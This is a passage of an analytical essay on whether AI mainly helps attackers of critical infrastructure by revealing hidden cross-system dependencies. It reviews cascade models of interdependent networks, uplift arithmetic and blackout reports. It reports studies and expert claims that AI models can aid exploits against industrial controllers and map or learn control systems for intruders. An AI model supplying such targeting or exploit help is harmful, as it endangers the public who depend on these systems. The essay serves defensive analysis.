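# Does AI help infrastructure attackers mainly by finding hidden dependencies?

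## The question and the terms it needs

Critical infrastructure is the group of systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel, transport and telecommunications. These systems depend on one another. A waterworks needs electricity for its pumps, the electricity company needs telecommunications to run its grid, and the telephone company needs electricity. *What are dependencies and why should I care?*, a primer from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives an example in which communications depend on electricity and the water system depends on communications, so a fault in the power supply can cut off the water supply. A sequence in which each failure causes the next is called a cascade.

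Attackers who want to damage infrastructure through its computers can get better at breaking in or at choosing where to break in. AI might help with either. Which one it helps with more matters to defenders, because an operator can repair flaws in its own equipment but needs information from other companies to learn who else would suffer if that equipment stopped.

*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for target choice. It summarises a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with officials, companies and researchers. Participants listed several ways AI might help attackers, from finding new ways in to escaping detection. The paper considers AI "more transformative" as a way to work out which systems and data flows to disrupt for the greatest effect. The reasoning is that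 the same break-in does little harm at one site and a great deal at another, and the facts that distinguish the sites are scattered over more documents than a person can read. Language models are good at pulling such facts together.

The rival answer is that AI helps attackers most by supplying exploits they could not have built themselves. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw in a system. On this view, working exploits are scarce, and knowing which substation matters most is useless to an attacker who cannot get into any substation. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported on a study of AI's ability to help with exploits, which involved Anthropic's model Claude and a kind of controller that water utilities use.

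### Dependency and interdependency

A dependency is one system's reliance on another to keep working. An interdependency is a dependency that runs both ways, so failures can pass back and forth. For example, power grids, transport and communications networks are coming to rely on AI, while AI relies on data centres, power, water and telecommunications (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, *Load-Bearing*, 2026). The reliance need not be equally strong in both directions.

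CIPedia's *Interdependency*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, notes that the literature often treats "dependency" and "interdependency" as synonyms. The national definitions it collects show this. Ireland's requires a mutual relationship, while an Australian one mentions only supply relationships between systems. The distinction between the two terms matters for cascades because a failure spreads only downstream along a one-way dependency, whereas an interdependency can carry it back to the system where it began and make the original failure worse.

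Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*, set out four types of dependency. CISA and many others still use this classification, and the examples here are CISA's. A physical dependency is reliance on something material that another system produces, as when a waterworks needs outside suppliers for its chemicals and electricity. A cyber dependency is reliance on information, as when a fuel terminal needs working computers for accounting and billing before it can distribute fuel. A geographic dependency comes only from a shared location, so one accident can break the gas, electric and water lines that run along the same strip of land. A logical dependency is any other link, usually through human decisions, law or markets. For example, travel restrictions in one state hold up goods on their way to another.

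The logical type is the vaguest. In *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, Petit and Lewis (2016) complain that it has become a catch-all for "human factors" which assessments rarely include. In *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024) still found how to apply and measure it under-explored. This may matter for AI because logical dependencies, which engineering drawings do not show, sometimes appear in contracts, regulations and news reports, and language models are good at reading those in bulk.

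### Links between organisations and links inside one

CISA's definition of dependency covers reliance both "within and among" infrastructure systems. That is reasonable for emergency planning, but an attacker would use the two kinds of reliance quite differently.

A cross-system dependency holds between separate infrastructures or operators, such as a gas network that needs electricity. An internal pathway is a link inside one organisation between its office network and its control systems. Knowing an internal pathway helps an attacker reach a machine, while knowing a cross-system dependency helps them predict what else will stop when that machine stops. Analysts have long made this distinction. Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* separates internal dependencies from upstream ones (what a facility needs from others) and downstream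 ones (what others need from it).

In practice, the two are easy to confuse. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management gives the supervisory control systems that manage water treatment as an example of a cyber dependency. If the water company runs those systems itself, the reliance is internal to the company. The fuel terminal is ambiguous in the same way, because its billing computers could belong to the terminal or to someone else.

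Discussions of AI often repeat this confusion, using evidence about one kind of link to support claims about the other. "Mapping", for example, can refer to either. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports the view of Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, that AI could help intruders quietly map out systems once they are inside an industrial network. This claim is about a single operator's network, so it doesn't support the claim that AI uncovers how infrastructures depend on one another, though it could easily be quoted as if it did. The term "hidden dependencies" should cover only dependencies between systems. Every intrusion into a plant involves finding some way through its network, so if internal pathways also counted, it would be true almost by definition that AI helps attackers mainly by finding hidden dependencies.

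### Hidden from whom?

A dependency is hidden when the people who would need to act on it do not know about it, and those people differ from case to case.

Sometimes the operator does not know that a dependency exists. The handbook chapter *System and Sector Interdependencies* recounts a US presidential commission's 1997 warning that technical complexity could let interdependencies go unrecognised until a major failure. Owners can also miss connections within their own systems. Dragos, an industrial security company, wrote that WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading malicious programs of 2017, had made owners aware that industrial networks had more connections to office computing "than many realized".

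In other cases each operator knows its own suppliers and customers, but no regulator, and perhaps nobody at all, knows how all the operators are connected. The security firm IOActive (2022) cites a 2017 report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as saying that no one understands how far electricity generation is coupled with other sectors.

A dependency may also be known to insiders and deliberately hidden from outsiders. Participants in the workshop that Crichton and colleagues describe pointed out that mapping an operator's networks, and then storing or sharing the map, creates something worth stealing. Finally, some dependencies are known to everyone but remain unfixed, because money is lacking or the fix is somebody else's job. These are not hidden, though people call them that after a disaster.

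A hidden dependency may be one that insiders already know about or one that nobody has noticed, and the difference matters to an attacker. If an AI model pieces together what insiders know, the attacker gains, but the operator may have a backup ready. If it infers a dependency that nobody had noticed, no one will have prepared for it. This is much harder, and evidence that AI can piece together what insiders know does not show that it can find what they have missed. US energy officials say that AI is helping them model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). But officials can draw on data that operators give to government programmes, which is an advantage over an outsider using the same model.

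### Breaking in, and knowing what to do next

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, for example by opening valves, starting pumps and tripping breakers. Operators typically use firewalls to keep OT strictly separate from office IT, because a compromised controller can be much more dangerous than a compromised office computer.

Exploit sophistication is the technical difficulty and novelty of the methods an attacker uses to break into or misuse a system. Trying a factory-set password ranks at the bottom, while combining several flaws unknown even to the manufacturer ranks near the top. Sophistication doesn't measure harm, so a crude attack on a critical pump may hurt more people than a sophisticated attack on a well-prepared utility.

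An attacker who gains access to OT also has more to do before causing damage. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) note in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* that people have described the exploitation of industrial control systems as "both easy and impossible". Both descriptions can be fair. Getting in may be easy because many controllers have little built-in security, but making a plant do one particular harmful thing requires an engineer's grasp of what the equipment does and what would damage it. They call this process comprehension, and the plainer term is process knowledge. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) divides an attack on a complex physical system into five stages. The discovery and control stages come between first access and damage. During them the attacker learns how the system works and how far software can push it,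 which may take months or years.

A third possibility is that AI mainly helps attackers learn how industrial systems work. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that obscurity used to protect these systems because only a handful of experts understood them, but that an attacker can now have an AI agent learn them instead. His remarks appear in CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on the summer's security conferences.

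The fourth candidate is speed. An AI agent can read, probe and retry around the clock, and an attacker can run many of them at once. Thomas made this point to Sabin about industrial networks, where a human intruder's patience may run out before the mapping is done. On this view, AI can help without finding or writing anything a competent attacker couldn't, as long as it makes each attempt take little time and effort.

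### Uplift

All four candidates are claims about uplift, which is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with AI over what the same attacker could achieve with other available means. The comparison with other means matters because, as Crichton and colleagues note, adding AI does not by itself create a new threat; capable and motivated attackers were already going after infrastructure. Suppose a group uses a chatbot throughout an attack and gets into a water plant with a factory-set password. The uplift may be zero, since the group could have looked the password up in the manual. The comparison has to leave the attacker without AI everything else a real one would have, such as search engines, textbooks, existing hacking tools and colleagues.

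Any measure of the uplift from an AI model also has to hold the attacker fixed, because no single figure applies to all attackers. A state team with its own control engineers may gain almost nothing from the model's process knowledge, while a criminal group without an engineer might gain a great deal.

A little arithmetic shows how the candidates differ. Let *N* be the number of attacks that someone attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *C* the average harm from a success, including harm to other systems. Expected harm is then

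*N × P × C*.

Speed mostly raises *N*, and better exploits raise *P*. Process knowledge also raises *P* if success means a physical effect, and it may raise *C* within the plant. Knowledge of cross-system dependencies raises *C* by helping attackers choose targets from which harm will spread. AI helps "mainly" by revealing dependencies if it raises *C* by a larger factor than the other terms, and if revealing dependencies is what causes that increase.

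*P* depends on every step of an attack, because the attack fails if any step does. For example, an attack whose three steps have invented success chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 succeeds 4% of the time. If AI makes the first step certain, the figure rises to 5%. If AI instead raises the last step's chance from 0.1 to 0.5, the figure rises to 20%. The last step is the bottleneck, the step that most limits the attack's success, and even large improvements to other steps add little while the bottleneck remains. Knowledge of dependencies is limited in the same way. When *P* is close to zero, even a perfect choice of target adds little, because its effect is multiplied by *P*.

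### What each candidate would look like

If one of the four is the main source of uplift, there should be evidence of this both in reports of real attacks and in experiments that compare attackers with and without AI.

| Main source of uplift | Expected in reports of real attacks | Expected in a controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of cross-system dependencies | Ordinary break-ins at unexpected targets, with most of the harm falling, as planned, on systems other than the one hit | The aided group gets into no more systems than the unaided group, but picks those whose loss does more damage elsewhere |
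| Exploit sophistication | Familiar targets fall to new or difficult techniques, well-defended sites among them | The aided group gets past defences that stop the unaided group, and the gap closes where defences are weak |
| Process knowledge | Intruders of a kind that used to stop at access now cause physical effects in the plant they entered | Both groups reach the controls, but only the aided group produces the intended effect |
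| Speed | Familiar attacks on familiar targets, in greater numbers or less time | The unaided group gets the same results once it has more hours or more people |

These signs are harder to tell apart than a table suggests, especially speed, which can be mistaken for any of the others. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. If AI removes that work, it may have supplied process knowledge or only saved time. The sensible test is whether the same attacker would have learned enough without AI within a realistic campaign. The gain is speed if the attacker needed only a few more weeks, and process knowledge if they would have given up or never understood the manual.

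An attacker can cause a cascade without intending to, for example by choosing a system for its poor passwords without knowing that a neighbouring service depends on it. Only evidence about how the attacker chose the target can show whether they knew of the dependency or were lucky. Such evidence is scarce because investigators usually work for the organisation that was attacked. They can recover the exploit from its machines, but they are much less likely to learn why the attacker chose that organisation. A lack of reported dependency-hunting is therefore weaker evidence that it isn't happening than a lack of reported novel exploits would be for those exploits.

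## Mathematical models of failures spreading between networks

Knowledge of cross-system dependencies can make an attack more harmful only if failures spread well beyond the system attacked and an attacker with that knowledge does more damage than one who picks targets blindly. Network theorists have studied whether these conditions hold since about 2010, mostly using imaginary networks. They found that two networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly after damage that either would survive alone. Power engineers replied that electricity doesn't behave the way the models assume, and that links between infrastructures can also stop a cascade.

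### Two networks that need each other

The standard model comes from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), which *Nature* published in 2010. The 2003 Italian blackout motivated the model, but it describes two abstract networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. A node might stand for a power station in A and a computer in B. A node's degree is the number of links it has to other nodes in its own network. Each node in A has one partner in B, and neither partner can work without the other.

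A node must also belong to its network's giant component, the one cluster that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes. The model treats every smaller cluster as dead. A cascade then goes as follows:

1. An accident or attack removes a random share of the nodes in A.
2. Some of the remaining nodes in A lose their connection to A's giant component and stop working.
3. Every node in B whose partner has stopped also stops.
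4. These losses break B up in different places, because its links run differently, and more nodes in B drop out of its giant component.
5. Their partners in A stop, which breaks A up further, and the failures pass back and forth until a round causes no new ones.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that the initial damage spares, and *S* the share still working at the end. The simplest case is a random graph, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. For a single random graph with average degree *k*,

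*S = p(1 − e^(−kS))*.

For two random graphs with the same average degree, coupled node for node, the model gives

*S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²*.

*e^(−kS)* is the probability that none of a node's links leads to the giant component. In a single network, a node works if it survived the damage and at least one of its links leads to the giant component. In the coupled pair, the node needs such a link in A and its partner needs one in B, so the bracket is squared.

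The square also makes the collapse sudden. When *S* is small, the chance of having such a link is roughly *kS* in one network but only *(kS)²* in both, so a small component cannot survive. In a single network, *S* shrinks smoothly to zero as *p* falls to 1/*k*. In the pair, *S* shrinks only to 1.2564/*k*, then jumps to zero as *p* falls below 2.4554/*k*. The paper's abstract misprints that last constant as 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554, as does a review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), also called *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*.

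Suppose the average degree is 4. A single random graph falls apart when 25% of its nodes remain, and the coupled pair when about 61% remain (2.4554 divided by 4). Solving the two equations gives the share of nodes still working after different amounts of random damage:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
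| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

With 30% removed, the working share of the pair falls to 65% when A breaks up, 59% when B does, and 57% in the next round, then settles near 56%. With 40% removed, the share falls to 53%, 43% and 39% in the same rounds, and keeps falling until nothing is left.

The collapse is dramatic, but only heavy damage causes it. When 10% of the nodes are removed, coupling adds only three percentage points to the loss. An attacker who can disable a handful of sites would gain very little from the coupling between networks this dense. Sparse networks are much more fragile. If the average degree is 2.5, losing just under 2% of the nodes destroys the pair, whereas a single network would survive until it had lost 60%. In this model, a small attack brings down both networks only if they were already close to the threshold.

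Near the threshold, the collapse also starts slowly. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of 128,000-node networks just below the threshold, and the share of working nodes stayed almost level for many rounds. In some pairs it then fell to zero, while others survived by chance. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, including Buldyrev and Havlin, suggest in their review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) that defenders could use this pause to halt a cascade with few resources.

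### Why hubs stop helping

In many networks, a few hubs have very many links while most nodes have only a few. A network is scale-free if the number of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k. The smaller the exponent, the more extreme the hubs. A single scale-free network withstands random damage very well, because it mostly hits minor nodes and the surviving hubs hold the rest together. If the exponent is between 2 and 3, a very large network keeps a giant component however many nodes disappear at random.

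Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupling removes this protection. Two coupled scale-free networks collapse once enough nodes fail at random, and for the same average degree, pairs with a broader spread of degrees withstand less random damage. One reason is that the model assigns partners at random. Most nodes have few links, so a hub in A is usually paired with such a node in B, and the hub fails as soon as its partner loses those links. The other reason is that for the same average degree, giving hubs more links leaves fewer for other nodes, so more nodes are easy to cut off.

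Engineers don't assign partners at random. A power company might well give its most important substations its most reliable communications, in which case the hubs would not depend on minor nodes. Valdez and colleagues list correlations between partners' degrees among the realistic features that later models have added.

*Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2010) considers the case where hubs are so well protected that damage always reaches the least connected nodes first. With an exponent of 2.8 and an average degree of 4, a single network protected this way never falls apart, but a coupled one does once it has lost about 54% of its nodes. An operator who hardens only its own largest sites can therefore still lose them when small sites owned by someone else fail.

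### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Few infrastructures depend on each other node for node. A control computer with its own battery, for example, keeps working when the local power supply fails. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, therefore vary the fraction of nodes in each network that depend on the other. In their simplest case, both networks have the same average degree and every node in B depends on A. If more than about 21% of the nodes in A also depend on B, the collapse is still sudden, and slightly more initial damage can make the difference between a large working network and none. Below that level, failures still pass back and forth, but B shrinks gradually to nothing as the initial damage increases.

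This suggests that backup supplies, besides keeping individual sites running, could turn an abrupt collapse into a gradual one, which operators have a better chance of noticing in time. Which sites get them matters because, according to Valdez and colleagues, making the best-connected nodes independent protects the network much better than making the same number of random nodes independent.

The figure of 21% applies only to random graphs. *Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) reports that in partly coupled scale-free networks, the giant component drops suddenly and then shrinks gradually to zero. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) reports a worse result for lattices, where each node links only to its nearest neighbours, as on squared paper. If partners can be any distance apart, even the slightest coupling makes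 the collapse sudden. An uncoupled lattice falls apart after losing about 41% of its nodes at random, while two fully coupled lattices collapse after losing about 17% each.

Lattices are in one way more realistic, since roads, pipes and power lines mostly join nearby places. But dependencies also tend to be local, as Valdez and colleagues point out, and when interdependent nodes in coupled lattices lie within about eight steps of each other, the collapse is gradual. Lengthening the dependencies up to that limit still reduces the damage needed to destroy both lattices, as Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023) explain in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*.

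The predicted behaviour of two coupled networks thus depends on how many nodes have backups, which nodes those are, and how far away their partners are. An outsider would find these details hard to learn, and a regulator might too. Valdez and colleagues call the lack of real data on coupled networks a significant problem for the field.

### What information is worth to an attacker

An attacker with a map can choose which nodes to remove. Huang and colleagues calculated how much this helps by making a node's chance of removal depend on its degree. Suppose again that two coupled random graphs have an average degree of 4, and that the attacker strikes both. The pair collapses when each network has lost about 22% of its nodes if removals are random, but only about 18% if a node's chance of removal is proportional to its degree. The informed attacker therefore needs about a fifth fewer removals.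 The 18% figure corrects the threshold formula printed in the paper, which omits a square that the derivation requires.

This gain is modest, but it isn't an upper limit. Random graphs have few hubs to target, and an attacker who always removed the best-connected remaining node would do better than one who merely favoured such nodes. Huang and colleagues also found that targeting matters more when degrees vary more widely. But in their calculation, every node is equally easy to remove. As they note, operators often defend hubs more heavily, so an attacker who targets hubs may cause more harm per success but succeed less often.

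Huang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how many links each node has inside its own network, which a single operator's network diagram would show. The attacker doesn't know which nodes in one network support which nodes in the other. The result therefore shows that a map of one network helps, but leaves open whether a map of the dependencies between networks would also help.

*Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks* (2019) considers two random graphs in which only some nodes depend on the other network, and compares attacks that focus on those nodes with attacks that avoid them. For a wide range of coupling strengths, attacks that avoid the dependent nodes can do more damage, even though removing a dependent node could start failures in both networks. This is likely because removing a dependent node also removes a route by which later failures could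 have spread between the networks.

Knowing the dependencies could still help an attacker in this model, but mainly by showing which nodes to leave alone. An attacker who had a map of the dependencies and followed the obvious strategy might do less damage than one who had no map and chose nodes at random. The map is useful only with a correct account of how failures spread, and an AI model that was good at collecting facts about dependencies would not necessarily have such an account.

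In some lattice models, the exact target hardly matters. Gross and colleagues describe coupled lattices that look stable, but where a hole above a certain size, anywhere in the network, grows until it destroys everything. This critical size is no larger in larger networks. An attacker would need to know that the system was in this condition and how large a hole to make, but would not need to find a special node.

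### Connections and power flows

All these models are topological, meaning they consider only which nodes are linked to which. In some of them, a failing node's load moves to its neighbours. In a real power grid, however, the current that a failed line used to carry spreads over all the remaining paths according to the laws of electricity, and may overload a line hundreds of miles away but not an adjacent one.

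Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They used a standard test network and data on 40 regional grids, with the real locations deleted. In each network they removed nodes at random or by one of four selection rules. They then measured the average distance between nodes, how many generators the average node could no longer reach, and the size of the blackout in a simplified model of power flow. The first two measures are topological.

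On all three measures, well-chosen removals did more damage than random ones, but the most damaging selection rule was different for each measure. Across individual simulations, the correlation between lost connections and blackout size was only 0.477, where 1 is a perfect match, and for random failures it was 0.210. Many disturbances that cut few connections caused very large blackouts. A topological map can therefore support the claim that some targets matter more than others, but it is a poor guide to which targets those are.

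The theorists have conceded much of this. Valdez and colleagues write that the model of Buldyrev and colleagues "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system, which the 2010 paper mentioned only as an illustration. Their main reason is that the model treats everything outside the giant component as failed. A section of a real grid that has its own power stations can keep working after it separates from the rest, and operators sometimes split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade. They still defend simple models, because an engineering model of a particular grid has so many parameters that its behaviour is hard to explain, whereas a simple model can demonstrate a mechanism that might be at work.

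### Links that stop a cascade

A link between two infrastructures can also help contain failures. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled networks in which a node that exceeds its load limit sheds its load onto its neighbours. If some of those neighbours belong to another network, that network can absorb part of the load. When the share of nodes with a link to the other network rose from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade would spread to more than half of a given network fell by 70%.

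Adding still more links made large cascades more likely again. Each new link lets failures spread from the other network, and it also raises the total load that the system can hold, which feeds larger cascades. Each network therefore has a number of links that minimizes its own risk of large cascades. That number is not the best for the system as a whole, because the extra load allows bigger cascades across all the networks. If the two networks differ in size or load, only one of them can have the number of links that suits it.

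This contradicts Buldyrev and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because the two models use different kinds of links. Buldyrev and colleagues model dependencies in the strict sense, where a node in one network cannot work without its counterpart in another. The links in Brummitt and colleagues' model are not strict dependencies, because they are routes along which load can move, as between neighbouring power grids, and a node can survive the loss of its counterpart.

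Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, dealt with a true dependency, between a power grid and the communication network that helps to control it. Korkali and colleagues' 2014 preprint describes the experiments. They took data from a real grid with 2,383 nodes, attached a similar communication network to a varying share of its nodes, and removed 5% of the nodes at random. They then compared the topological model with three models that included power flow:

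- In the ideal version, the communication nodes have reliable batteries and keep working through a power cut. Control centres can see overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand to relieve them.
- In the non-ideal version, a communication node may fail when its area loses power, and the more power the area loses, the likelier this is.
- In the vulnerable version, the loss of a communication node also immediately shuts down the generators and customers' supply at the matching point in the grid.

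In the ideal and non-ideal versions, more coupling made the grid steadily more robust, because it let the controllers who could stop a cascade reach more of the grid. In the vulnerable version, more coupling made the grid steadily less robust, as it did in the topological model. Korkali and colleagues regard the vulnerable version as unrealistic, since designers try to prevent that behaviour. In all of their models, the best level of coupling was either none or as much as possible, whereas in Brummitt and colleagues' model it was somewhere in between.

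Valdez and colleagues accept these results and argue that they fit the theory. Adding control computers can only help if their failure never causes equipment to fail, but if it does, coupling is harmful, as the topological models predict. So the disagreement comes down to whether the equipment at each installation keeps running safely when it loses contact with its controls. Valdez and colleagues add that control system failures have often played a crucial part in real catastrophic blackouts, which suggests that the harmful case may not be as far-fetched as Korkali and colleagues think.

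The finding that coupling lowers risk is good evidence about accidents but weaker evidence about attacks, because Korkali and colleagues tested random failures, in which a communication node either works or stops. An intruder might instead keep the node working and use it to send harmful commands. The connections that help controllers stop a cascade would then help the intruder start one. They mention in their introduction that automation may let cyberattacks reach more critical components, but their simulations don't include this.

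Nobody has settled the matter by experiment because researchers cannot control real infrastructure, as Gross and colleagues note. They reproduced the sudden collapse in the laboratory with two layers of superconducting material, which carries current without resistance until it gets too warm. Each layer alone lost this property gradually, at its own temperature. When the layers were stacked so that heat could pass between them, both lost it abruptly and at the same time. The experiment confirms that mutual dependence can cause a sudden collapse in a physical system, but it is no evidence that a grid and its communication network depend on each other in the same way.

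### The dispute over Wang and Rong's paper

In 2009, Jian-Wei Wang and Li-Li Rong of Dalian University of Technology in China published "Cascade-based attack vulnerability on the US power grid" in *Safety Science*. It was a topological study of how an initial failure might spread. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher details vulnerability of West Coast power grid* reported that Wang, then a graduate student, had worked from publicly available information and that the US Department of Homeland Security was looking at the research.

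On 10 March 2010 Larry Wortzel, a military strategist and China specialist, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that researchers at Dalian had published a paper on how to attack a small part of the grid to cause "a cascading failure of the entire U.S." *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US*, the Benton Institute's summary of a *New York Times* story, quotes him. IT World Canada had mentioned only the West Coast. DOD Energy Blog (2010) complained that the paper had become known in some circles as a blueprint for Chinese attacks.

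Wang told the newspaper that researchers in the field usually say "attack" when they want to see what would happen, and that the goal was to make the network safer. Independent American scientists who read the paper agreed that it was a conventional technical exercise and no use for taking down a grid, according to the part of the story in Memex's *For 'attack' read 'protect'*. But the columnist Austin Bay defended the worried analysts. In *Cyber-Vulnerabilities*, Bay (2010) wrote that the paper dealt with known weaknesses in the grid and ways to attack them.

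The American scientists had the stronger argument, as tests by Hines and colleagues show. Wang and Rong's model had predicted that attacks on a certain class of nodes would cause disproportionately large failures. An earlier topological study had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar data. When Hines and colleagues attacked that class of nodes in their power-flow model, the blackouts were much smaller than those from random failures. They defined the load on a node somewhat differently from Wang and Rong, so this was not an exact replication. But an attacker who followed Wang and Rong's paper would probably have done less damage than one who chose targets at random.

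Bay's worry did have some basis, because Hines and colleagues found that some ways of choosing targets cause much larger blackouts than choosing at random. A better model could therefore have been more dangerous. Besides a diagram of connections, their own model needed planning data on power flows and line limits, which they obtained through a US regulator's controlled-access process. An AI model that pieced together a grid's layout from public documents would lack the flow data, as Wang and Rong did. It could produce a detailed and convincing list of targets, but the attacker would have no good way to check whether the list was right, with or without the AI.

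## Accident reports from power grids

After a large blackout, official investigators piece together what happened from control-room logs and recordings of the grid's voltage and frequency. Their reports show how real failures spread, whereas models of cascades rely on assumptions about this. The reports also often show who knew about the weak point beforehand. Investigations of five accidents between 2003 and 2025 suggest that somebody usually knew, and that a grid can collapse without any failure in gas, water or telecommunications.

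### Texas: a loop documented ten years earlier

Many power stations in Texas burn natural gas, while gas wells, processing plants and pipelines need electricity. In February 2021 this mutual dependence made a power shortage worse. A winter storm froze equipment at power stations, gas wells and processing plants, which limited the supply of electricity just as demand rose, according to the American Public Power Association's *APPA applauds FERC, NERC for report on February 2021 cold weather outages* (2021). ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, ordered rolling power cuts to prevent a collapse. Some of the cuts hit gas facilities, so the power stations received even less fuel.

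*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) is the official investigation by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity was unavailable in ERCOT's area, equal to nearly half the area's record winter demand. At the worst point, grid operators had deliberately cut off 23,418 MW of demand, the most in US history. Over 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

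The dependency was not hidden from those who needed to act on it. After a similar freeze in 2011, FERC and NERC described how gas shortages and power cuts aggravated each other, and recommended finding out whether power companies could exempt critical gas facilities from rolling cuts. Ten years later, most of the gas facilities investigators surveyed still had no such exemption. Donelan's *FERC releases final report on Texas power outages* (2021) notes that the 2021 storm was one of four cold spells in a decade that threatened the Texas grid. Investigators of earlier ones had also concluded that better protection from cold would have prevented most of the outages. Yet more than 20 power stations had no plans for winter weather, according to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*.

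Texas is good evidence that a documented dependency can go unrepaired for a decade, but it is weaker evidence that dependencies cause most of the harm. Frozen equipment at power stations caused more outages than fuel shortages did. According to FOX Weather, 81% of the freeze-related outages happened at temperatures within the stations' own specifications. When cold disrupts two industries at once, the failures can look like a cascade even if neither industry caused the other's. Without the cold spell, an attacker who understood the gas loop perfectly would have faced a grid with far more power to spare.

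### What National Grid and Heathrow each knew

Late on 20 March 2025, a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London cut power to the surrounding area, and Heathrow Airport closed almost completely the next day. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) reviewed the incident for the government and the energy regulator. NESO's *North Hyde Review Interim Report* put the number of customers who lost supply at 66,919, while the final report gives over 70,000. The outage affected more than 1,350 flights and almost 300,000 passengers, according to *National Grid 'failed to fix substation fault that shut Heathrow'* (Sweney, 2025). It also disrupted road and rail services.

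Heathrow depended on National Grid's substation, and each company knew part of the risk. National Grid had taken a moisture reading in 2018 that pointed to an imminent fault in a transformer, but had not acted on it. Heathrow knew it could lose power and rated a total loss as a high-impact but low-probability event, according to The Independent's *Cause of catastrophic power outage that shut down Heathrow revealed* (2025). Its internal electrical network could not keep the airport open when the substation failed.

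These two facts mattered much more in combination. Heathrow's estimate of the probability depended on the condition of equipment it didn't own, and a customer would not normally see a moisture reading in a supplier's maintenance records. National Grid had the reading, but British network companies did not generally know which of their customers the government had designated as critical national infrastructure, although Heathrow's importance was obvious without that information.

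The dependency was fairly obvious, since any large airport relies on nearby substations. Outsiders could not see how likely the substation was to fail, or how badly the airport would cope if it did. The likelihood of failure would matter little to attackers, who intend to cause the failure themselves. Knowing how badly the airport would cope would help them a lot, but the airport already knew this.

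### Ohio: alarms that stopped without warning

In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, the people who knew about the problem worked for the same company as those who needed to know. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, used software to alert its control room to problems on the grid. Shortly after 14:00, this software stopped working. FirstEnergy's computer staff found that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. The operators, who had received no alarms, did too little to relieve the remaining lines. A few minutes after 16:00, the failures began to spread across the region.

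*August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario and cut off 61,800 MW of demand. Parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The alarm failure is the best-known cause of the 2003 blackout, but it belongs to only one of the four groups the Task Force named. The other three were poor understanding of the system, poor tree trimming, and too little diagnostic support from the regional coordinators responsible for overseeing the utilities. The Task Force also found that earlier North American blackouts had "strikingly similar" causes, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

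The operators' reliance on their alarm software was a dependency within FirstEnergy. The cross-system dependency was that neighbouring utilities relied on FirstEnergy to keep its lines within safe limits. Every engineer in the region knew this, because it is how a shared grid works. But the neighbours had no way of knowing that FirstEnergy's operators could no longer see what was happening, and for over an hour the operators didn't know either.

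### Did power and communications failures feed each other in Italy?

Six weeks later, on 28 September 2003, nearly all of Italy lost power. Buldyrev and colleagues, whose model was inspired by this blackout, described it as a cascade between two networks. Power station shutdowns caused communication nodes to fail, and those failures shut down more power stations.

UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), by the association of grid operators in continental Europe, gives a different sequence:

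1. At 03:01, while Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity, a heavily loaded line in Switzerland sagged towards a tree, and the current jumped across. The line shut down, and much of its load moved to a second Swiss line, which could safely carry it for about 15 minutes.
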